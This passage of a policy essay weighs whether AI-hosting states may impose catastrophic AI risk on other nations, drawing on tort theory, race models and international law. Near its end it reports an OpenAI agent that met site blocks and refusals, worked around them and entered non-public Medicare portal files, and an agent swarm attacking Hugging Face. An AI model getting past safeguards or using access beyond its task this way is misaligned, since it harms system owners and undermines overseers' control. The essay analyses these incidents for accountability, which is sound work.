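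Fletcher also separated excuses from justifications, and A could offer either. If A says that a rival left it no real choice, it is offering an excuse, like that of a cab driver who jumps from his moving cab to escape a gunman. The excuse may free A from having to pay, but C's right remains. Fletcher also allowed ignorance as an excuse, but that is hard to plead for a government that has signed a declaration about catastrophic harm. If A says that AGI will do more good than harm, it is offering a justification. It is claiming a right to run the risk, and if that claim succeeds, C has no complaint.

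### Are the risks comparable?

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argues in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) that Fletcher's theory fails because nobody can say which risks are of the same kind. If one neighbour keeps an ocelot and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement, both create "risks from above", since ocelots like to pounce from high places. The two risks cancel out under that description, but they have nothing in common if described more narrowly. Fletcher had raised the same difficulty himself, using the example of one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods.

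The difficulty is real but limited between states. Pakistan has no frontier developer, but it has nuclear weapons, and an American official could reasonably say that Pakistan also endangers people who never agreed to it. The official could say something similar to large oil exporters about the climate. Peru and Kenya have a stronger complaint because, under any sensible description of the risks, they impose nothing on Americans comparable to a chance of killing them all. Exposed states' complaints therefore differ in strength under this test, and some of the governments that complain most may have the weaker ones.

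Hurd's second argument is more troubling for AI than for ocelots. She says a risk is an estimate that somebody makes from limited information, because the event itself either will happen or will not. Two people can therefore compare risks only if they agree on whose estimate to use. Insurers can base an estimate for dog bites on past claims, but there are no past claims for AGI, so A may honestly put its risk at 0.01% while C puts it at 5%.

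Hurd also denies that a risk wrongs anyone until it causes harm. In her view, someone who walks under a suspended safe, never learns of it and goes home unhurt has lost nothing. This is a fair point about compensation, which was Fletcher's subject, but it matters less to a state that wants its neighbours to stop being reckless. That state needs only what Hurd accepts, that a person who takes reckless risks may be blameworthy and that the criminal law may punish recklessness before anyone is hurt.

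Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, also rejects Fletcher's test, finding no compelling moral reason behind it. He thinks two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. C still has a strong case on the first, because A and B could avoid the risk by not building AGI, while C cannot avoid it. On the second, C's case depends on who would gain from AGI. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes two possible futures, one where most of those gains bypass the Global South and one where location stops mattering.

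Slavny's first consideration is a stronger basis for C's complaint than Fletcher's test, because it does not require anyone to compare an AI laboratory with a coal plant.

### The host state's own people

One objection is that saying one nation endangers another means blaming a whole population for the decisions of a few thousand people. An American nurse who has never worked in AI imposes no risk on a nurse in Nairobi. She is in the same danger, and nobody asked for her consent either. If we apply Fletcher's test to persons, both nurses have the same complaint against the developers and the officials who let them proceed.

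Much of this objection is right. Holding the American nurse responsible would be unjust, and a moral claim about "nations" should name the companies that build the systems and the governments that could restrain them. But the border still matters to some extent. Douglas and colleagues (2025), writing about ethical risk in AI, distinguish the people who decide on a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. They use "domination", a term from political theory, for a relationship in which someone's decision harms a person who had no say in it. The American nurse has a small say, because she can vote, lobby and sue, and her legislature could stop a training run in California. The Kenyan nurse can do none of these things in the United States, and her own legislature cannot stop the run.

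The American's say may not amount to democratic consent. Häggström thinks such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so on this point they are closer to Kenyans than to Americans, and the unfairness does not follow borders exactly.

Borders still affect whose deaths a government counts. Porchlight Books' *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, an extract from a book on climate policy, argues that a nation should take into account the harm it does to others, and that governments should therefore use the worldwide cost of a tonne of carbon, not just the domestic cost. The same reasoning applies to AI. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a government that counted only American deaths would leave out nearly 96%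 of the deaths in a human extinction. It would still have a powerful selfish reason to prevent extinction, but it might refuse an expensive precaution that would be well worth the cost if everyone counted. Foreigners could fairly object to that, even though Americans would die too.

### Where ordinary risk ends

Every state puts foreigners in some danger. Its airlines carry infections, its reactors may leak, and its drivers sometimes hit tourists. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker thinks someone who believes in strict moral duties would struggle to oppose AGI without hypocrisy, because we all raise other people's risk of death when we drive to work or catch a disease we might pass on.

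If everyone has a right against every risk, nobody may do anything. Philosophers, including Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff in a 2012 survey listed on PhilArchive, call this the problem of paralysis. The obvious solution is a threshold below which a risk violates no right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) reports an objection from Robert Nozick. People who believe in rights hold that stealing even a pin violates them, so they cannot say on principle that imposing a small enough probability of harm does not. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of the threshold.

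The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tries to judge risks without reducing them to a single number. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then asks what could override it. He does not think a benefit to one person can justify a danger to another, so a large total benefit is not enough to override the right. But he does accept exchanges of risk. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. Similarly, a factory may put me at risk even if I never use its product, as long as someone else bears the risk from a factory that supplies me.

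Requiring only that everyone gain from an exchange of risks is still too weak, as Hansson shows with a society of two classes. The upper class lives safely, while the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains, but the arrangement is plainly unjust. His final rule therefore allows a risk only if it is part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

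Hansson wrote about people within a society, but his two classes could easily be two groups of countries. Ordinary foreign risks mostly pass his test. Kenya, for example, accepts foreign aircraft overhead, sends its own aircraft abroad, and follows the same safety rules as everyone else. Frontier AI does not yet involve such an exchange. A host state could answer that Kenya will benefit from cheap medical advice and better harvests, but under Hansson's rule it would have to show that Kenya's share of the benefits was fair, and a few useful products would not be enough.

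Even without an exact threshold, some cases are clear. Häggström would ignore a one-in-10³⁰ chance of extinction, which he thinks is smaller than the chance of starting a global catastrophe by crossing the street. He puts the current danger from AI in double-digit percentages, far above anything he would accept, though he concedes that others may contest this. People differ widely about risks between those extremes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction for continued AI development. The 1.99% in the three-state example falls just under that limit, but C's people might question why Aaronson's limit should decide the matter.

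Any threshold must also apply to the total risk, because a state that approved each project separately could truthfully call every one acceptable while the total kept growing. Häggström warns that if regulators allowed each new model a 2% chance of ending the world, our species would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases. The exact number is 35 if the risks are independent. In the three-state example, if A and B each took a new 1% risk every year, a catastrophe would become more likely than not in the thirty-fifth year.

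### Consent, and whose

The taxi passengers could refuse. If exposed states had the same power, a refusal by any one of 191 governments would stop every frontier project. Hansson says that requiring actual consent would create "a society of stalemates" even within one town, where any resident could forbid everyone else to drive. The arbitrators in Lac Lanoux refused to give even one neighbouring state such a veto. There is also a moral objection to a veto. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that an ethics of risk must protect the rights of people who impose risks as well as the rights of people who bear them.

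This defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but exposed states need not make that demand. Fletcher, who took their side of the argument further than most, wanted compensation rather than prohibition. The philosopher Endörfer also expects compensation to play a large part in any compromise over risky activities that bring great benefits. Compensation can be paid after a mine is flooded but not after an extinction, so in this case exposed states have to be treated fairly before the harm occurs.

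Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give if they did not know what position they would hold in society. Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off do best, and John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest average welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this thought experiment helps with real risks. In the three-state example, it is useful mainly for judging who should decide. Someone who might be born in C, and who knew that most people are, would be unlikely to agree that only A and B get a say. The thought experiment does not help judge the size of the danger, because everyone faces a 1.99% risk wherever they are born.

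Even if we require less than unanimity, the result depends on whether we count governments or people. In his work on international justice, Rawls treated peoples as the parties to a fair agreement, while critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge thought the parties should be individual human beings. India has one of the 191 governments outside the United States and China, or about half a percent, but almost 23% of the people. Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand inhabitants, would count as much as India if we counted governments, but for practically nothing if we counted people.

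Asking governments for consent is much easier than asking individuals, because governments have ambassadors and can sign agreements. But a president who gave his country's approval in return for a data center would be trading away a protection that belonged to his citizens, and if they could not remove him, it is hard to see how his signature could count as their consent. Asking individuals avoids this problem, but Americans and Chinese would then be entitled to the same vote as Kenyans, and the complaint would no longer be one between nations. A majority also cannot really consent for the rest. Häggström cites Hansson's view that nothing short of an individual right to opt out should be called informed consent, and Häggström asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent".

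The better view is that the claim belongs to individual people, since they are the ones who would die, and that a government may press it for its people to the extent that it answers to them. A democratic government in C then has real standing to bargain with A, while a dictatorship there would have less, although its people are owed just as much.

### What exposed peoples could ask for instead

Information comes first, because C cannot judge whether A's risk is 0.01% or 5% without knowing how A arrived at its figure. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) would also require those who want to build AGI to demonstrate that its risks are manageable, but it does not conclude that governments should prohibit development. Putting the burden of proof on developers would reverse the legal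 position, in which the complaining state has to prove its case.

C's people could also ask for a voice before the decision. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of how AI companies' essays describe the future, finds that the essays present the populations AGI would affect most as intended beneficiaries who take no part in shaping the plan. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes a global deliberative process legitimate enough for every nation in the race to adopt its results. That is a lot to expect, because a government that believes it is about to win has little reason to accept a conclusion it dislikes, however fairly others reached it. Still, a hearing would burden A very little, and refusing one is difficult to defend to people whose lives are at stake.

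Giving C a share in setting the limits would require more of A and B. Suppose the three states agreed to keep the total risk at or below 1%. A and B could both continue if each cut its own risk to 0.5%, for a total of 0.9975%. If A kept its full 1%, B could not build at all. The limit would depend heavily on the voting rule. With one vote for each state, A and B could outvote C and set the limit wherever they liked. Among the actual members of the UN, the same rule would favor the exposed states, which vastly outnumber the hosts and could together set the limit at zero. Requiring agreement from a majority of the hosts and a majority of the exposed states would avoid both results, but the states would still have to decide what limit applied until they agreed.

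Exposed states could also ask for payment in advance. Hurd objected that Fletcher's theory would tax people for the risks they create instead of making them pay for the harm they cause. She imagined officials trying to price every rottweiler, barbecue and unlit staircase. Taxing a handful of frontier developers would be far easier to administer, and people would receive the money while they were still alive. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* considers such a tax for AGI, but notes an argument that the uncounted cost of a misaligned superintelligence tends towards infinity, and that nobody knows what form an infinite tax should take. A tax anywhere near that size would work as a ban, so asking for it would again amount to asking for a veto.

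## The view that host states may go ahead: benefits, rivalry and national discretion

The American and Chinese governments have not offered other countries a veto over their AI developers or a tax on them, and both intend to keep building. Their defenders argue that AI will do far more good than harm, that a rival would continue if either stopped, and that each country is entitled to choose its own technology policy. Many people who fear AI accept at least one of these arguments.

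The Trump administration talks about AI mostly in terms of winning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described a race for "global dominance" in AI, compared it to the space race, and promised the American people a golden age. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, credits the American lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In September Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen.

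China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious when he visited the White House on 24 September. He said that AI must always remain "under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026), he urged the two countries to use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and to prevent misuse together. But he did not offer to slow Chinese development. Before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same.

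### Benefits that cross borders

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the case for the benefits with more feeling than either president. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

If he is right, much of the gain would go to people in other countries. A malaria vaccine designed in California would save far more lives in Africa than in America. Many exposed governments want more access to AI. Stopping development could therefore harm the people the no-harm rule is meant to protect, because some of them would die waiting for a cure.

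This argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent a quarter of those deaths, 15 million more people would die for every year it was delayed, which is about 0.18% of the world's 8.3 billion people. On these assumptions, a year's delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.18 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should therefore oppose the delay, while someone who thinks an extra year of safety work would cut the risk from 5% to 4% should strongly favour it.

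The calculation's assumptions favor going ahead. It assumes that AGI would start saving lives immediately and that the cures would reach poor countries. It counts every death equally, although disease mostly kills the old and extinction would kill children too, and it ignores everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Even so, it shows that the size of the benefits cannot determine whether to go ahead. A delay only postpones them, so the decision depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk.

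Under Article 10 of the prevention articles, states weigh an activity's benefits against the possible harm abroad. A German court made a similar comparison in 1927, in a dispute between German states over water that sinks out of the Danube. It held that one must consider both one side's gain and the other's loss.

Article 10 lists advantages for the state of origin but not benefits to people elsewhere, such as cures in Kenya. The list is not exhaustive, and states could agree to count those benefits. A host state that relied on them would need some evidence that foreigners would receive them, such as a commitment on prices or access. The Action Plan's promises to Americans would not be enough.

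Under the article, it also matters whether the state could get the same result by other means. Some of the promised benefits do not need AGI. According to the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, AI systems can already generate models of protein structures and new materials. A host state can therefore count in its favour only the advances in medicine and science that AGI would add to what safer, more specialised systems could deliver.

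Extinction is hard to weigh in this kind of balance because compensation would be impossible afterwards. When a paper mill kills a neighbouring country's fish, the mill's owner can pay for them out of its profits, and the two countries can negotiate the amount. The more defensible reading is that states may weigh a very small chance of extinction against benefits if they have good evidence that it is very small. A rule that no benefit can ever outweigh a chance of extinction would also prohibit activities whose chance of causing it is absurdly small. For AGI, states do not have good evidence that the chance is very small, because the estimates are so far apart.

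A favourable balance would not release the host state from its main duty, which is to prevent harm. Article 3 imposes that duty however useful the activity is, and Article 10 only guides negotiations. For example, a hospital that burns its waste near a border must filter the smoke even though it saves lives.

### The rival who would not stop

Amodei's second reason to build is that if careful developers refuse, AI may end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Trump makes the same argument more bluntly. In either version, a host state that stopped would leave the lead to someone worse, which could put the exposed states in more danger than before.

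Suppose state A would create a 2% risk of global catastrophe by building AGI, and state B, which is less careful, would create a 5% risk. Whether A makes the world safer by going ahead depends on how B responds.

| What B does | Total risk if A goes ahead | Total risk if A stops |
|---|---|---|
| B gives up if A wins, but carries on if A stops | 2% | 5% |
| B builds its own system whatever A does | 6.9% | 5% |
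| B gives up if A wins, and there is an even chance that it would also stop if A did | 2% | 2.5% |
| B gives up if A wins, and would certainly stop if A did | 2% | 0% |
| Racing raises A's risk to 4% and B's to 8%, only the winner builds, and A wins three times in four | 5% | 5% |

Defenders of the race have the first row in mind, where A is right to continue. Their argument works only if A really is more careful than B and A's victory would prevent B's project instead of adding to it. B must also be fairly likely to carry on alone, which with these numbers means a chance above 40%. The race must also not make both sides so careless that A's advantage disappears, as it does in the last row.

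Each side is likely to think that it is the careful one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". The paper gives the advantage of leading the race over following as

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

V is the value of the prize, I is the cost of the investment, D is the damage from a catastrophe, and the two π terms are a player's estimates of the chance that its own AGI, or its rival's, would be safe. If a player thinks both are equally likely to be safe, the last term is zero. If it thinks its own system has a 98% chance of being safe and its rival's only 95%, the last term equals 3% of the damage, so a worse catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to race. Two rivals can both believe their own system is safer, although they cannot both be right. The formula compares only leading with following, so it leaves out the possibility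 that nobody builds.

American claims to be the safer side became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, concedes that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. These incidents don't show that Chinese developers are more careful, but a host state that relies on being the more responsible side ought to offer evidence that it is.

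The evidence on whether China would stop is thin too. Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, writes in the Hindustan Times that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as an attempt to hold China back. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to keep cutting-edge technology an American monopoly. These reactions suggest that China would reject a slowdown on terms set by an American company. They are much weaker evidence of how China would answer a reciprocal offer from the American government, which Trump has shown no interest in making.

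In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when pausing would serve a state's own interests. In their model, each of two states either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they are nearly level and fear defeat more than disaster, and both pause if they fear disaster enough. In other cases, both would prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep it, or the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing to try to catch up.

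The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. At a 15% risk, a state that was otherwise certain to win would gain on average from racing, compared with getting nothing, unless it thought a catastrophe was more than 5.7 times as bad as victory was good. A government that counted foreign deaths as well as its own would reach that threshold sooner. The model includes only the two competitors, so it cannot be used to determine what they owe to anyone else. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

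The case for going ahead also depends on how much the winner stands to gain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Bessent and Trump both assume the winner takes everything. This assumption leaves the least room for agreement. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count.

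Fear of losing the race can also lead a government to accept very high risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Exposed states would have particular reason to object, because people in a country such as Peru could die from a decision they had no part in.

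Even where rivalry is a good reason not to stop, it is a much weaker reason not to take precautions. A can test its developers' systems and warn other governments of the dangers without giving up its lead, unless those precautions slow it down a great deal. The no-harm rule mostly requires such precautions. Ohemeng-Boamah, in the Mail & Guardian, argues that the mistrust between Washington and Beijing strengthens the case for standards that an international body can verify.

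### Another state's wrongdoing, and the plea of necessity

A host state might go further and argue that its rival's recklessness excuses its own. The law of state responsibility generally rejects this argument. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), each state is responsible for its own conduct. A state may respond to another's breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply, but it may direct them only at the wrongdoer.

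In 1915 a German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a ship from neutral Portugal. Germany justified the sinking as retaliation for British violations of the law of naval war, but an arbitral tribunal held in 1930 that a state may retaliate only against the state that provoked it. Kenya has likewise done nothing to the United States or China, so neither can use the other's carelessness to justify endangering Kenyans.

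A host state could argue that due diligence requires whatever lowers the risk, and that stopping would raise it. This is a better argument than asking to be excused, because it treats the rival's behaviour as a fact that bears on which precautions work. The ICJ limited a related argument in the Bosnian genocide case, holding that a state cannot escape its duty to prevent genocide by showing that its own efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded. That reasoning would rule out a defence that restraint was useless, but not one that proved restraint was harmful.

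The remaining possibility is for a state to plead necessity, admitting that its conduct would otherwise break the law but claiming that an emergency left it no choice. Article 25 allows the plea only if the conduct was the "only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the duty or of the international community as a whole. A state that helped to create the emergency cannot plead necessity.

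Hungary tried this defence after it abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube in 1989 because it feared for its water supply. A treaty with Czechoslovakia required Hungary to build that part. In 1997 the ICJ found that the dangers were too uncertain to count as an imminent peril, that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways, and that it had helped cause the situation. The Court accepted, however, that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain enough. It also found that Czechoslovakia had broken the law by diverting the river, and held that wrongdoing on both sides had not ended the treaty.

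A host state would struggle with every part of this test. It would have to show that a rival's lead in AI was a grave and imminent peril, which would be awkward if it had also argued that AI's dangers were too speculative to trigger the no-harm rule. Racing is not the only way to avert that peril while the rival is willing to talk, and the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI. A state that had spent years promoting the race would also have contributed to the emergency.

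The condition about other states' interests is the hardest to meet. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes necessity as a defence for breaking an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". Exposed states facing extinction would not be less imperilled than a superpower at risk of falling behind its rival. The host state could argue that its rival's system would threaten everyone and that it was racing on everyone's behalf. But it would then be claiming to protect other states by exposing them to a danger they had not accepted, and it would need to prove that its own system was much safer than its rival's.

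### A government's right to choose its own policy

The argument from discretion has firmer legal support, since Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration protects a state's right to its own policies. A state may also choose how to meet its duty of due diligence, so one government might license its laboratories while another relies on inspections, liability or criminal law.

Trump's slogan before Xi's visit, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", can be read this way. It means the Department of Justice will prosecute people who break the law with AI. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases. It also sets up a voluntary scheme for testing models and states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing of new ones. In the Action Plan, the administration argued that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", according to AGORA's text.

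One sensible argument for this freedom is that the technology changes quickly, experts disagree about its dangers, and an early rule could lock in a bad idea. A government close to the laboratories should also know more about them than a court in The Hague. Martin and Kelly note that the Action Plan also criticises the UN and other international bodies for burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and calls for rules that promote innovation instead. An exposed state has no legal right to insist on the regulations it prefers.

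But Principle 21 pairs the right with a responsibility to other states, and the International Law Commission introduces the prevention articles by recalling that a state's freedom to permit activities on its territory "is not unlimited". The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion made the standard of care objective, so a government cannot meet it by pointing out that it won an election on the policy.

Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions. The Court held that countries' discretion over these plans is limited and that the plans must meet a stringent standard of care, rejecting some governments' argument that the content was up to them. By analogy, a host state could choose how to supervise its developers, but a court would still judge by an objective standard whether its method was adequate for the danger.

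This leaves a host state free to refuse a pause, foreign inspectors and a particular test, provided it has other effective ways of controlling the risk. Relying on prosecutors alone would be harder to defend, because they usually act after a crime, and a system's accidental escape may involve no crime.

### The developers ask for a slower pace

Until 2026, host governments could assume that their leading companies wanted to go as fast as possible. On 12 September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet.

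Amodei wants independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training, though according to The New Indian Express, the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators.

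The Straits Times's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled agreement. Trump called the warnings "a hoax". Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, also thinks the risks are overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would handicap newer rivals. He added that a developer afraid of its own unreleased model could slow down without needing permission.

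Sacks has a point about motives. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in the lead loses less from a limit on the pace of development than one trying to catch up. His advice that Anthropic slow down on its own is less convincing, because it ignores the competition that Trump gives as the reason for not slowing down. Amodei thinks some of the coordination he wants would need government support to be legal.

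Amodei also still makes the argument from rivalry. He wants to preserve the American lead, and The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China, partly through controls on chip exports. Such controls might give American developers time to be careful, but they also make it easier for Beijing to treat the whole plan as an attack.

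Amodei's change of mind is a stronger objection to the argument from benefits, because he expects more from AI than almost any politician does and still thinks an extra year or two of safety work would be worth the wait. It also affects the host states' legal position. A government can dismiss a foreign diplomat's fears as uninformed, but it will find it harder to claim that no properly informed observer foresaw the danger when the heads of its own leading companies had asked for more time.

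## Whether host states are exercising due diligence: the Medicare portal intrusion as a test

A host state that goes ahead must still take proper care, and we can check that care one duty at a time. The state should authorise dangerous work in advance, have someone assess the risks, supervise the people doing the work, tell other states about the danger, and warn them quickly in an emergency. As of late 2026, the United States and China do parts of this for their own people and very little for anyone else.

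### Permission to train or release a model

Neither country requires developers to get permission before training a frontier model. China comes closer, because under measures in force since August 2023 a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. In practice this works like a licence. But the assessment mostly covers what the chatbot tells its users, and the measures exempt developers that offer nothing to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally, or offer it only abroad, without this approval.

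The United States has no equivalent, and the testing under Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary. This gap is less legally damaging than it looks, because the ICJ has not confirmed that the duty to authorise is customary international law.

### Assessment and supervision

California has had a law on frontier developers since January 2026. It requires the largest ones to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, to report on each new model when they release it, and to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The last requirement is the most useful to people abroad, since a model can do damage during testing, well before its release. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed legislation on frontier developers.

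International law treats a country and its provinces as one state, so the United States may count these laws among its own precautions. It would then have to explain why Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Under California's law, the developer assesses its own risks by its own method. That may be enough, because the ICJ lets each state decide what an assessment contains. The harder problem is that a state is supposed to use the assessment to decide whether the activity may proceed, and no American official makes that decision.

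Federal supervision rests on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, whereas the ICJ expects a state to pass good legislation and enforce it vigilantly. The Accord could also be used against the United States, because non-binding standards help to show what a careful state would do. Now that the president has endorsed outside audits, the government's lawyers can hardly argue that requiring them would be excessive.

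China's government has far more control over its companies, but its published rules mainly protect people in China from the services they use. The rules on humanlike chatbots that took effect in July 2026, for example, would not help a hospital in Peru if a Chinese laboratory's test disrupted it.

### Telling other states

Both countries require reports of some incidents to their own authorities. Since November 2025, operators of networks in China have had to report serious cyber incidents to the government within four hours, or within one hour if critical infrastructure is affected. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it kills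 or injures someone, so an agent that breaks into a foreign computer and hurts nobody will usually fall outside it.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the American government announced a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. It could help everyone if it stops either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the prevention articles require notice to every state likely to be affected, and this channel leaves out the other 191 members of the UN. Governments such as Australia's and Kenya's still depend on the developer choosing to notify them.

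### The intrusion

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to look up public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The website blocked its access to some information, but the agent got in anyway. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

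OpenAI found the intrusion in August while reviewing old test runs, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough".

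If Australia had brought a claim against the United States under the no-harm rule, jurisdiction would have been the easy part, since OpenAI is an American company working from California. OpenAI has also admitted what its agent did, so Australia would not have needed to prove who was behind the intrusion, which is often the hardest thing to prove about a cyber operation.

### The harm was small and left nothing broken

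The claim would probably fail on the first question, whether the harm was significant. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to OpenAI's statement in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that the information later became publicly available.

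Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent consulted, but OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of this. The conflict could matter because stolen credentials could have let someone else in later, though nobody has reported that this happened.

Australia's main loss was probably the time its officials spent finding out what had happened. Daniel Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asked the government how much staff time the response took and what other work was delayed, and nobody could tell him. He has a good point that this shifts part of the cost of a company's research onto foreign taxpayers. But that cost is a poor basis for a legal claim, since the Trail Smelter tribunal refused to compensate the United States for the cost of its investigations.

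The second question, whether the consequences were physical, goes against Australia even more clearly. Data crossed a border but there was no physical damage, so a strict reading of the prevention articles excludes the case. The rules that some governments accept for cyber operations would not cover it either. The *Tallinn Manual* requires serious adverse consequences, and Australia's own published position is that a state should take reasonable steps when it is *aware* of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory and is able to end it. This intrusion was over long before anyone knew about it. It may also not have been an internationally wrongful act. *Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute commentary by the researcher Cory Alpert, points out that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended it either.

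Australia would do better to complain about the risk. Under the 2025 climate opinion, a state can breach the duty of prevention before anyone suffers harm. Australia could therefore argue that the United States lets companies run poorly guarded agents on the open internet, and that one of them will eventually get into a more important system than a statistics page. Information Age reports that the agent that entered the portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models. It had met several refusals and worked around them. The incident is decent evidence that such agents will break into systems they were told to stay out of, but Australia would also have to prove how bad the damage could get, and the incident is weak evidence of that.

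### What the US government knew in June

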